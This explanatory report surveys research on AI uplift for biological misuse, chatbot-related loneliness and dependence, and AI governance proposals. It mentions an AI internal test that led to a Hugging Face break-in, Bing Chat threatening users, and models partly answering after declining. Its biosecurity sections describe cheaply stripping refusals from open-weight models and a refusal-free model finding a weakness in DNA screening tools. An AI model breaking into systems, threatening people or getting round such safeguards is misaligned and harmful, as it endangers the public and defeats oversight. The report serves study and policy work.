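Early sceptics doubted that chatbots added anything, since the information was already online. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) treats this as an open question, but notes that a chatbot can combine many sources, simplify them and mention things the user didn't know to ask about.

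### Models without refusals

Esvelt's group then asked what would happen if a developer released a model's weights. For *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* (2023), Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues recruited 17 people, from complete beginners to graduate students in synthetic biology. The participants pretended to be terrorists and looked for a way to obtain a historical virus to which most people now have some immunity. They had to be open about their intentions so that even a model with imperfect safeguards would detect the danger, and its refusals could stand in for those of a future model with reliable safeguards.

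Participants used two versions of Llama-2-70B, Meta's largest open-weight model at the time. The ordinary version nearly always refused to help, while the other, which outside developers had trained to answer anything, nearly always tried. That training had cost about $200, compared with an estimated $3 million to $6 million to train such a model from scratch. The researchers spent another $20 training the uncensored version on virology papers, but this didn't noticeably improve it.

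None of the participants got all the information they needed in one to three hours, though one came very close. The researchers could extract a complete plan in about half an hour, but only because they had the expertise to recognise and ignore the model's mistakes, and people with that much expertise need the model least.

The study shows convincingly that safeguards in an open-weight model are cheap to remove. But it again had no group that used only the internet, so it doesn't show that the uncensored model was more useful than a search engine. Gopal and colleagues reply that they never claimed the information was unavailable elsewhere. They argue that people use chatbots for things they could look up because it's easier, and that a plan that looks easy is more tempting. Jasper Götting, a researcher at the non-profit SecureBio, similarly told Transformer that getting an answer in one piece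 is very different from trying to find the parts yourself and probably failing. Both arguments are plausible, but neither comes with data on whether the model helps more than a search engine.

Gopal and colleagues proposed that developers who release a model's weights, or fail to secure them, should be liable for any catastrophe above a set size, even if someone else modified the model. Developers would have to carry insurance, so a model that posed a greater biological risk would cost more to release.

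### A test that most virologists fail

SecureBio and MIT Media Lab researchers, with others at the Center for AI Safety and the Brazilian university UFABC, next tried to measure the models' virology knowledge. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes their Virology Capabilities Test, which appeared in 2025. Each of its 322 questions describes a laboratory problem, often with a photograph, and the test-taker must say what went wrong or what to do next.

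Virologists wrote more than 500 questions from their own experience, and other experts reviewed them without knowing who had written them. The team dropped any questions that non-experts could answer by searching the web and left out material it considered too hazardous. To set a human baseline, virologists answered questions matched to their own specialities and averaged 22.1%.

| Model | Score | Percentile among the experts |
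|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | 33.6% | 75th |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 37.6% | 81st |
| o3 (2025) | 43.8% | 94th |
| GPT-5.5 (tested before release, April 2026) | 52.0% | 100th |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | about 54% | 100th |

The GPT-5.5 score comes from SecureBio's pre-release assessment, and the last row comes from SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. The percentiles compare each model with the experts on the questions those experts answered.

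The specialists' average of 22.1% is surprisingly low for questions in their own field. The answer counted as correct is the one a few virologists agreed on, and SecureBio suggests that a model trained on the writing of the whole field is better at finding this consensus than any one person. Some of these answers may also be open to dispute. The team noticed several questions on which the AI models consistently gave a different answer from the official one.

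Comparing scores from different developers requires care. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that companies reported variants of the test differently, and that the report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19 applicable reporting criteria for any one evaluation. A newer version of the test has 279 questions, but *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results only for the 107 that don't need an image, so its score isn't directly comparable with the others.

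Even a perfect score would show only that a model gives good advice. It wouldn't show that a beginner could follow it.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, made the comparison that the early studies lacked. At Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, they randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety filters. Everyone received four hours of training in using such models before learning which group they were in.

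The participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that used harmless materials and together resembled producing a virus. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions beyond the goal of each task. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. The 95% confidence interval for AI's effect runs from cutting the success rate by about three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6.

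AI may have helped with some of the work. In growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in its favour about 6% of the time. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average, and more of its members got through 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

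The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial was too small, with only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It's reasonable to conclude that mid-2025 models didn't turn most beginners into competent virologists, but not that they made no difference.

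### Why good answers weren't enough

In a Virology Capabilities Test question, an expert has already noticed the problem, decided which details matter and described them in the right terms. Outside the test, users have to do this themselves. A beginner may not realize that the cells they are growing are dying, or notice if a chatbot's explanation is wrong.

Chatbots are also a poor way to learn some physical skills. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because a video can show how to handle a sample without contaminating it. Two fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. But people who used the models more didn't do better at growing cells, so encouraging more use might not have helped.

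The models also made mistakes, often suggesting the wrong sequences and materials in the DNA assembly task. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner but was no more likely to request the right ones. Over the eight weeks, its members became less convinced that AI was helping, while people in the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped them.

Results are very different when the whole task is done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), beginners with AI often matched or outperformed experts, and the models' safeguards did little to stop them. The hard part for beginners therefore seems to be the laboratory work, at least for now.

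### What the 2025 models leave open

The trial ended on August 22, 2025. Participants had started with models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, and got GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks. GPT-5.6 Sol has since scored about ten percentage points higher than o3 on the virology test. Hong and colleagues say that newer tools built for biology make far fewer errors with sequences, which the participants' models handled badly. They warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

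A new trial still might not find a large effect. Models had already overtaken the median expert on the virology test in February 2024, more than a year before the trial began, and most beginners in the trial still failed. Models that score higher on the same kind of question may not fix whatever was holding the beginners back. Testing this would require repeating the trial with 2026 models, more participants and easier intermediate goals, so that enough people succeed for any difference between the groups to show.

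People with some experience may also be more important to study than beginners. SecureBio's testers thought GPT-5.5 was probably less useful to novices because it tended to withhold practical details, but that its advice on research direction could help experienced people. War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* similarly argues that AI already lets moderately skilled people modify existing viruses in ways that used to require experts. It adds that AI can't invent an entirely new virus or replace the supplies needed to make one. The novice trial has little bearing on more experienced people because it excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience.

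### SecureBio as an outside tester

SecureBio, also in Cambridge, developed alongside Esvelt's MIT group. Esvelt, Emily Soice and Anjali Gopal listed it as a second affiliation on their 2023 papers. According to *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026), SecureBio's AI team tripled in 2025 and shifted its attention from the knowledge models contain to whether they make people more capable of causing harm.

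SecureBio now tests some models before release. OpenAI switched off its biological content filters for the assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol and suggested ways to get the most out of the model, while SecureBio controlled the methods. After the limited release, SecureBio also tested the safeguards. The model correctly answered 99% of harmless prompts but refused only 66% of high-risk ones, while the best models refuse over 90%. GPT-5.5 sometimes declined a task but still supplied part of the answer.

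### Checking orders for DNA

Anyone who wants to build a virus from published genetic data needs physical DNA, which laboratories usually order from specialist companies. These companies can compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This safeguard works whether the customer learned what to order from a chatbot, a textbook or a colleague, so companies can use it without first settling how much AI helps people build viruses.

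Soice and colleagues want all DNA synthesis providers, and laboratories that make organisms or viruses for paying customers, to screen their orders. They recommend a cryptographic screening service with a database that is verifiably up to date. Encryption helps because customers want to keep their designs private and a public list of the most dangerous sequences could help an attacker. Esvelt is affiliated with the SecureDNA Foundation in Zug, Switzerland, which works on this kind of screening. Soice and colleagues also suggest removing under 1% of biomedical papers from the training data. Stephen Casper and his colleagues later tested similar filtering on open-weight models.

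Not all companies screen orders, and some screening software can miss a dangerous one. SecureBio tested whether a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without refusals could get past screening tools, and on most attempts the model found a known weakness in a commercial tool. SecureBio says the method would be inconvenient in practice, and the version intended for release refused the task. Companies can use tests like this one to find and fix weaknesses in their screening software.

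A bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would require American companies that make and sell synthetic DNA to screen orders. Coller called for its passage in *We Aren't Ready for the New Age of Biological Threats*, while the bill was still before the Senate. Coller also wants a permanent government programme to develop vaccines and treatments quickly, because a single screening failure could be enough to cause harm.

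## Chatbots, loneliness and dependence

Researchers at the Media Lab, including Pattie Maes and Pat Pataranutaporn, study people who already talk to chatbots every day. They look for harms such as loneliness, emotional dependence and a weaker grasp of one's own work, which are less dramatic than the disaster that Kevin Esvelt's group, also at the Media Lab, is trying to prevent.

The case for studying these harms first is largely about scale. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, handles 20,000 queries a second, about a fifth of Google Search's volume. People spend about four times as long with companion chatbots as with ChatGPT. Chronically lonely people have a nearly 30% higher risk of death, so even a slight effect on loneliness would matter if it reached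 enough users. Researchers can also test for these harms in volunteers now, unlike the harms of superintelligence, which doesn't exist yet.

Earlier research found both benefits and possible harms. Fang and colleagues mention several studies in which people felt less lonely after using a chatbot, including *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* by Julian De Freitas and colleagues. But in research on the companion app Replika, some users came to feel that the chatbot had needs and emotions they had to attend to, which could harm their mental health.

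### Four weeks with ChatGPT

Fang and colleagues, seven of them from the Media Lab and four from OpenAI, ran a larger and longer experiment. They paid American adults $100 to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and 981 people finished. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of nine combinations of format and conversation type. The format was text, a neutral voice or a warmer, more engaging voice. Some people could talk about anything, while others got a daily prompt that was either personal ("Help me reflect on what I am most grateful for in my life") or non-personal (such as how historical events shaped technology).

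Participants filled in four questionnaires, and the researchers averaged the answers to each:

- Loneliness, from 1 to 4, covers feelings of isolation. The average at the start was 2.22.
- Socialising, from 0 to 5, covers contact with family and friends. It started at 3.23.
- Emotional dependence, from 1 to 5, covers distress at being away from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it. It was 1.45 after the first week.
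- Problematic use, from 1 to 5, covers compulsive use that interferes with the rest of life. It was 1.20 after the first week.

The table gives the estimated differences in final scores, after adjusting for starting score, age, gender and the other rows.

| Comparison | Loneliness | Socialising | Dependence | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice instead of text | −0.04 | 0.01 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
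| Engaging voice instead of text | −0.03 | 0.03 | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Personal prompts instead of free choice | 0.03 | −0.01 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| Non-personal prompts instead of free choice | 0.02 | −0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| More daily use, by one standard deviation | 0.03 | −0.05 | 0.11 | 0.04 |

The first four rows compare conditions that the researchers assigned at random. The last row compares people who chose to spend different amounts of time with ChatGPT, so it shows only a correlation.

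All these differences are small. Moving one answer on the eight-question loneliness scale by one step changes the score by 0.125, about three times the largest figure in that column.

These results are also less certain than they look. Fang and colleagues report most of the differences between voice and text as statistically significant, but the statistics in their table fit a data set of 4,905 rows, five for each of the 981 participants, instead of one row each. If the analysis did count everyone five times, the margins of error should be about 2.2 times as wide (√5). The lower dependence with the engaging voice and every figure for time spent would still be significant, but the differences in loneliness between the assigned conditions would not. In a second analysis in the paper, which accounts for repeated measurements of the same person, no assigned condition had a significant effect.

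Adjusting for time spent also gives up some of the benefit of random assignment. People with the engaging voice used ChatGPT for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for text. Longer use is therefore one effect of the engaging voice, and comparing people who spent equal time leaves it out. Dropouts are another problem. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, fewer than two in five are in the results. If lonely people left one condition more often than another, the groups were no longer comparable by the end.

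Across all conditions, loneliness and socialising each fell by about 0.02 points a week. Every participant used a chatbot, so the study can't establish whether ChatGPT caused either change. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the holidays or the time of year might have been responsible.

### Why heavy users are lonelier

The strongest pattern in the trial is that people who used ChatGPT most ended up lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on it. Chatbots might isolate people, isolated people might turn to chatbots, or something else, such as a divorce, could cause both the isolation and the heavy use.

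*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper that OpenAI published with the same Media Lab researchers, found some support for the second explanation. People who socialised less at the start of the trial later used ChatGPT slightly more (a correlation of −0.09). Longer use was also correlated with a larger fall in socialising (−0.22), but differences in use account for less than 5% of the variation in that change. Researchers can adjust for how sociable people were at the start, but not for unrecorded events during the trial, such as a bereavement, that could affect both use and socialising.

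In the same paper's data on ordinary use of ChatGPT, most signs of emotional conversation appeared 3 to 10 times as often in voice chats as in text. In the trial, where the researchers chose the format, voice users showed no clear excess, and by Fang and colleagues' count the text conversations were more emotional. Phang and colleagues conclude that people who want emotional contact tend to choose voice, so the data from ordinary use alone could have suggested, misleadingly, that voice itself made conversations more emotional.

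OpenAI studied ordinary use by running automated classifiers on more than 3 million conversations, so that nobody had to read them. The classifiers checked for 25 signs of emotional involvement, such as the chatbot calling the user "honey" or the user asking for support. The team also followed about 6,000 heavy users of the voice mode for three months. Most of these heavy users almost never triggered most of the classifiers. The signs appeared regularly among the top tenth, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. Over the three months, most users' habits stayed about the same or became less emotional, while a small group's became more emotional.

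OpenAI also received 4,076 replies to a survey, and only a minority of respondents considered ChatGPT a friend. The survey was voluntary and appeared only on the website, while voice mode was at first available only on phones, so the survey may have missed many of the people it was meant to reach.

Average effects can hide what happens to a small group of users. ChatGPT had more than 400 million weekly users when the paper came out. If one in a thousand depended on it emotionally, that would be 400,000 people, but a trial of 981 would probably include only about one. The trial's heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes a day, and Fang and colleagues saw no extreme use. Their results are therefore mildly reassuring about ordinary users but provide very little evidence about someone who talks to a chatbot all evening.

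### Writing essays with ChatGPT

Dependence on a chatbot need not be emotional. In the trial, heavier daily use was associated with a larger rise in dependence among people assigned non-personal topics than among those who could talk about anything. Fang and colleagues wonder whether some users come to rely on a chatbot for decisions and lose confidence in making their own.

Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025), in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, looked for a related effect in 54 people writing essays. One group used ChatGPT, another used a search engine, and the third had no tools. The Decoder reports that most participants were students from five Boston-area universities, and that everyone had 20 minutes to write each essay on a question from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. Each person wrote three essays over four months, staying in the same group. Eighteen people then returned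 for a fourth session, in which the ChatGPT users wrote unaided and those who had used no tools used ChatGPT.

The researchers used electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, to measure how strongly the signals at different electrodes were related. These connections were strongest in the group without tools and weakest in the ChatGPT group. ChatGPT users also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from them. In the fourth session, the former ChatGPT users had weaker connections in two frequency bands, which Kosmyna and colleagues interpret as a sign of under-engagement. They call the possible long-term harm "cognitive debt".

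Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in a comment on the preprint, calculate that the design needed about 159 people. That figure assumes a medium-sized effect and a 95% chance of detecting it, which is a demanding standard, and a smaller study can detect a large effect. Their objections to the EEG analysis are more serious. Kosmyna and colleagues ran up to 1,000 statistical tests without clearly explaining how they corrected for the number. Without correction, about 50 of 1,000 tests would look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. The study also called a connection "significant" if it was stronger in one group than in another, so the number of significant connections doesn't show how active anyone's brain was. In at least one frequency band, the ChatGPT group appeared to have more of these connections than the group without tools.

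The ChatGPT users' trouble with quoting is easier to believe but also less surprising, because people tend to remember sentences they wrote themselves, and these users hadn't written all of theirs. The search engine group quoted just as well as the group without tools. Stanković and colleagues point out that this fits poorly with the idea that people build up more cognitive debt as they hand over more of the work.

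The final session is too small and too confusing to show whether the effect lasts. People wrote about topics they had already covered, so familiarity could have changed the results. The preprint also gives contradictory accounts of which of the two groups quoted their essays more accurately. A comparison group that kept the same tool for a familiar topic would have helped separate the effect of switching tools from the effect of practice.

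Press coverage went much further than the evidence. Transformer's *No, ChatGPT isn't 'making us stupid'* describes a run of headlines saying that ChatGPT makes people dumber. Kosmyna and Hauptmann (2025), in *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"*, answered that claim with "No!" and asked journalists not to write "brain rot", "damage" or "LLMs make you stop thinking". They also complained that many people had used language models to summarise the paper. But the paper's term "cognitive debt" was always likely to make headlines, and its abstract says that ChatGPT users "consistently underperformed at neural, linguistic, and behavioral levels".

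Better evidence on learning may come from schools. *PAUSE* (2026), which presents a tool to help people reflect on how they use AI, describes an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with tutoring software over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problems AI could do for them, and they later remembered less in supervised tests. The sample is far larger and the students were doing real schoolwork, but this is a before-and-after comparison, and other things in education changed during those years.

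### A community of people with AI partners

In *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), Pataranutaporn and colleagues studied people who already consider themselves attached to a chatbot, analysing the most popular posts in a Reddit community with more than 27,000 members. Many people weren't looking for a partner and became attached while using a chatbot for something else. Members posted pictures of themselves with their AI partners, and some wore wedding rings. They described feeling less lonely and having support at any hour, but also emotional dependence, losing touch with reality, and grief when a company updated the model.

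The grief deserves attention because a company can cause it in thousands of people at once by releasing an update. But the posts can't show how common any of these experiences are. Popular posts are the ones other members liked, and the community defends its members against stigma, so someone who regretted the relationship might well post elsewhere or leave. Nobody measured the members' loneliness before they started using their chatbots, or compared them with similar people who didn't have one.

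Even counting relationships in such communities is difficult. Fabes (2026), in *Me and My Bot*, used several language models to classify 5,504 posts from eight Reddit communities about AI companions. Only 45% concerned the writer's own relationship with a bot, although the search terms favoured posts about attachment. Of the posts about bots in general, 85% contained no emotional language from the user, compared with 33% of those about the writer's own bot. Measuring the mood of a whole community would therefore mix two very different kinds of post. *Technically Love* (2026) tries to avoid this by collecting only posts from across Reddit in which people disclose a romantic relationship with an AI. That should give a clearer picture of the people who post about these relationships, though it still excludes anyone who doesn't post about theirs.

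### From studies to tests of models

Maes and Pataranutaporn are among the faculty of Advancing Humans with AI (AHA), an MIT Media Lab programme that member organisations partly fund. According to the Media Lab, AHA studies how AI affects thinking, emotion and social life, invents systems meant to help people thrive, and tries to get companies and policymakers to act on research. It also gives grants of $5,000 to $10,000 and runs a Global Observatory to track AI's effects in different cultures.

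The programme held a workshop in October 2025 to design benchmarks for human flourishing, attended by about 80 experts from more than 40 institutions. The workshop led to ImpactBench, a set of 18 benchmarks from researchers at MIT, the University of Southern California, the University of California, Berkeley, and elsewhere. Their subjects include emotional dependence, independent thinking, child safety, and health, legal and financial advice. ImpactBench uses long conversations with simulated users of different ages and backgrounds, rather than the single prompts used in most chatbot tests, because its designers think real harm builds up over time.

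Testing chatbots on simulated users is a sensible way to find bad behaviour before release, and it is much faster than a four-week trial. But a simulated user can't become lonely, so someone has to decide in advance which replies are harmful. The trial suggests that those judgements could easily be wrong. The text chatbot was empathetic in 47% of its messages, compared with 43% for the engaging voice and 29% for the neutral one. It also reminded people more often of the value of human relationships. Yet its users ended up slightly more dependent than those with the engaging voice. A benchmark that rewarded empathy would have ranked the text version first. The designers could test the same models in trials with people to see whether their scores predict who becomes dependent.

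### A trial that could separate cause from choice

To find out whether chatbots make people lonely, researchers would have to assign how much people use them instead of letting people choose. They could recruit people who don't yet use a chatbot for company, including many who are already lonely, and randomly assign half of them to use a companion chatbot for a year. The other half would get a similar app without AI, such as a diary. The researchers would follow everyone, including people who stopped using the app. They would ask participants how they felt and, with permission, count their calls and meetings with friends.

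If chatbots cause loneliness, the group given one should become lonelier on average. If lonely people are just more likely to choose chatbots, the two groups should stay about equally lonely, though the heaviest users in the chatbot group would probably still be its loneliest members. If companions help, as some of the earlier studies found, the chatbot group should become less lonely than the other, and the year's results would show whether the benefit lasts.

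Given the spread of scores in Fang and colleagues' data, such a trial would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 points in loneliness. Detecting a difference as small as the 0.03 in their table would take more than 2,000 in each.

New users may never become as attached as the people in the Reddit community, so heavy users need a separate trial. Researchers could pay a random half of them to cut their time with a chatbot by about two thirds for three months. Stopping altogether could be cruel to someone who considers the chatbot a partner, and even those cutting down would need support from a counsellor. They might feel lonelier for the first few weeks whether or not the chatbot had been helping them. If by the third month they were seeing their friends more often than the control group was, the chatbot had probably been taking up time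 they would otherwise have spent with other people. If they were still lonelier than the control group and saw no more of anyone, it had probably been helping.

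## MIT's proposals for governing AI

In late 2023 the Schwarzman College of Computing and MIT's Washington office published policy briefs on who should be legally responsible for AI's harms. A committee of 13 academics, including Daron Acemoglu and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, advised on the briefs. The College's dean, Daniel Huttenlocher, wrote the main brief with his deputy, Asu Ozdaglar, and David Goldston, who directs the Washington office. They wanted to keep the United States ahead in AI while limiting the damage the technology could do.

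### Existing law first

*A Framework for U.S. AI Governance* (Huttenlocher, Ozdaglar and Goldston, 2023) builds on the fact that governments already regulate most high-risk work. It proposes that the rules for people who do a job should also cover AI that does it, and that the same agency should enforce them. MIT EECS's *MIT group releases white papers on governance of AI* gives the example of medicine, where the law already forbids people to impersonate a doctor. A company that sold an AI system posing as a doctor would break the same law.

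This approach stops companies from using AI to get around existing rules, and it doesn't require a new law for every new product. But some laws depend on what a person intended, and Huttenlocher and colleagues leave open how those laws should apply to AI, which they say has no intentions. They also want stricter rules where AI can do things that people can't, such as mass surveillance or producing realistic fakes of real people.

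An agency can only apply its rules if it knows what job an AI system does, so providers would have to state a system's intended purposes before deployment. Regulators could prescribe what the statement must contain, or courts could decide this case by case.

### A language model in a medical product

Huttenlocher and colleagues use the term "AI stack" for an arrangement in which one AI product runs on another. For example, a small company might sell doctors a tool that reads patients' notes and suggests diagnoses, and that runs on a large developer's general language model.

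Under the framework, the Food and Drug Administration would oversee the tool, and the company would have to declare what the tool is for, such as helping doctors diagnose adults. The company and the hospital using the tool would be mainly responsible for how it performs. The language model's developer might share liability if it had promised that the model could read drug doses and the model then confused milligrams with micrograms.

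Suppose a doctor uses an AI diagnostic tool meant for adults on a child, and it misses an illness. Huttenlocher and colleagues think users should bear the blame in a "fork in the toaster" case, when they do something any reasonable person would know not to do. But a provider would usually have to show both that the user should have known better and that it couldn't have foreseen or prevented the misuse. Here, the provider could easily foresee that a doctor might use the tool on a child, and it could make the tool check the patient's age. The provider would probably be liable even if its manual said "adults only", so it would have a good reason to add the check.

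An audit before launch might catch a problem with a medical AI tool, but the test patients may differ from those at the hospital that buys the tool. A later audit could use real cases, though the auditor would need confidential records. Companies can manipulate both kinds of audit, so Huttenlocher and colleagues want public auditing standards, perhaps set by a non-profit like the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies.

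The weak point in this chain is the contract between the two companies, because a start-up has little power to make a leading AI developer guarantee anything. Huttenlocher and colleagues acknowledge that customers must be able to demand enforceable guarantees but don't explain how a small customer would get them.

### Who would oversee the rest

Huttenlocher and colleagues suggest that the government might need a new agency, with as narrow a scope as possible, for the uses of AI that no existing agency covers. A self-regulatory organisation could do much of the detailed work under federal oversight, as the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) does for American brokers. Such a body could hire specialists and update its standards quickly, but it might be too sympathetic to the companies it oversees.

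*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes that governments require AI companies to buy oversight from private regulators. Competition might produce better regulators, but companies would be tempted to pick the most lenient one, so governments would have to supervise the regulators closely.

### The companion briefs

*Large Language Models* (Kim, Andreas and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) adapts the framework to models without a single purpose. Its proposed rules depend on how general a model is and how its developer makes it available.

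| Availability | General model | Specialised tool |
|---|---|---|
| Used only inside the company | Disclosure | Existing rules for the field, support for outside audits |
| Hosted online by the developer | Monitoring and disclosure of uses, guardrails, audits | Existing rules, support for outside audits, guardrails |
| Downloadable | Risk assessment before release, documents on training data, tests and unsuitable uses | Existing rules, risk assessment before release, documents on training data and intended uses |

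The proposals would also make developers liable if someone used a downloadable model to cause foreseeable harm. Regulators could introduce strict standards gradually. For example, American regulators announced the rule requiring backup cameras in cars four years before it took effect. Developers that adopted safeguards early could get lighter oversight.

In the main framework, Huttenlocher and colleagues recommend that the government require labels on AI-made images. In another brief, *Labeling AI-Generated Content*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2023) point out that a label can tell people how an image was made or warn them that it is misleading, and that these are different purposes. An "AI-generated" label would apply to a family photo from which AI has removed a stranger, but not to real footage shown out of context.

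Their surveys in five countries found that both kinds of label made people less confident that the events shown had happened. Labeling every AI-made image would therefore probably reduce belief in accurate ones too. Labels may also do little to make AI-generated messages less persuasive. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) reports this result from an experiment with 1,601 Americans.

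The economists Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson wrote the brief on work. According to MIT Sloan, their proposals included equal tax rates on employing workers and on owning machines, and limits on workplace surveillance. *How Policy Can Help Ensure the Proper Use of AI*, a brief on schools by DiPaola, Salazar-Gómez and colleagues, followed in July 2024. It describes how the federal government could support AI in classrooms, such as by setting technical standards and helping schools buy suitable products.

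That was the latest entry on MIT Schwarzman College of Computing's *AI Policy Briefs* page in May 2026, but some of the researchers have continued the work elsewhere. *Building pro-worker AI* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026), a proposal for the Hamilton Project at Brookings, sorts technologies by whether they make human skills more valuable. A robot that installs cables makes electricians' skills less valuable, while fibre optics gave electricians new work. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson want governments to use research grants, prizes and changes to the tax code to encourage technologies that make skills more valuable.

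The economist Joshua Gans argues in *WTF is pro-worker AI* that the term "pro-worker AI" is unclear. The classification by Acemoglu and colleagues partly supports his objection, because they call three of its five categories ambiguous. An official awarding grants would often have to guess whether a new tool would create work or replace it.

### Harm before anyone declares a use

The strongest objection to the main framework is that a general model can be dangerous before anyone has declared a use for it. The internal test that led to the Hugging Face break-in had no product, customer or intended purpose for a regulator to examine. Hacking is already illegal for people, but American computer-crime law mostly depends on intent, the problem Huttenlocher and colleagues left open.

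They accept that the developer of a general model can't list all its uses, so they suggest requiring the developer to say whether certain uses, such as medical advice, are intended, and to block unintended ones. The developer might also have to try the model on a small scale before wide release and monitor its use afterwards, as drug companies often must. Kim and colleagues go further, calling for a risk assessment before any release and a process for notifying regulators when a developer releases a general model.

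This is a good answer for models that reach the public, but a much weaker one for a model that does damage inside the company, because most of the duties apply only when a model is released. In the table above, an in-house general model is subject only to the disclosure duty. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) advises policymakers to identify the actor best placed to prevent a harm, and during an internal test that actor is plainly the developer.

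The European Union (EU) had to make a similar correction while writing its AI Act. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the draft at first covered only systems with a specific purpose, and legislators added rules for general models after ChatGPT appeared.

### Whether to wait for evidence

When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, he said that policy had to rest on empirical evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that waiting for evidence of a danger before regulating it can prevent that evidence from appearing, because AI companies hold much of it and have little reason to publish it. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, for example, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause.

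There is also more evidence of harms that are easy to measure and have happened before. Researchers can easily check whether a chatbot insults an ethnic group, but subtler prejudice in how it describes people is harder to detect. Past success can also mislead, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which completed nine successful flights before it exploded in 1986.

Casper and colleagues divide regulation into two kinds. Substantive rules limit what companies may do, like a ban on a food ingredient. Max Tegmark's proposed halt to the most powerful models would be one. Process rules govern how companies work and what they record, like a requirement to print nutrition facts on a packet. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a reason to delay substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because those rules produce the missing evidence.

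They list 15 process rules and similar measures, including outside risk assessments, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and records of how to shut a system down. By their count, the EU had nine of the 15 fully in place in February 2025, while the United States had one, a government AI safety institute. Another measure would require companies to register their most advanced models, including any they never planned to release. That would cover much of the gap in the 2023 briefs. Hadfield-Menell worked on both sets of proposals.

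Requiring records matters partly because companies have a reason not to keep them: if an engineer emails a manager about a danger, a lawyer can later use the email against the company in court. Casper and colleagues expect that developers would take more care if they had to write risks down and courts could compare their records with competitors' records. But companies might respond with vague, carefully lawyer-edited reports, so regulators would need to specify what a useful report contains.

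Casper and colleagues' comparison with the tobacco industry, which demanded more proof to delay regulation, is less convincing. A bad motive for requesting evidence doesn't make the request wrong. The academics they mainly criticise, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, also supported model registries and incident reporting, though without saying what regulators should do about them. Casper and colleagues fairly criticise five of the 17 for not disclosing ties to industry. But the two groups' policy disagreement is narrower than the comparison suggests, and is mostly about whether governments should make such measures compulsory now.

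Casper and colleagues also underestimate how much the burden varies from one requirement to another. They call the risk of some unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible", which is easy to accept for a registration form but harder for an outside assessment of every advanced model.

### The rules in late 2026

Illinois has come closest to what Casper and colleagues wanted. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on July 6. The act made Illinois the third state with safety rules for large AI developers, after California and New York, and the first to require independent audits.

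The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the yearly audits begin a year later. The audits apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $1 million penalty is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that needs an audit.

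Illinois's requirements apply before a company declares a use for a model. According to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026), large developers must regularly send the state summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. They must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if someone could soon die or be seriously injured. But this reporting depends on companies noticing incidents, and OpenAI seems to have been slow to trace the Hugging Face break-in to its own models.

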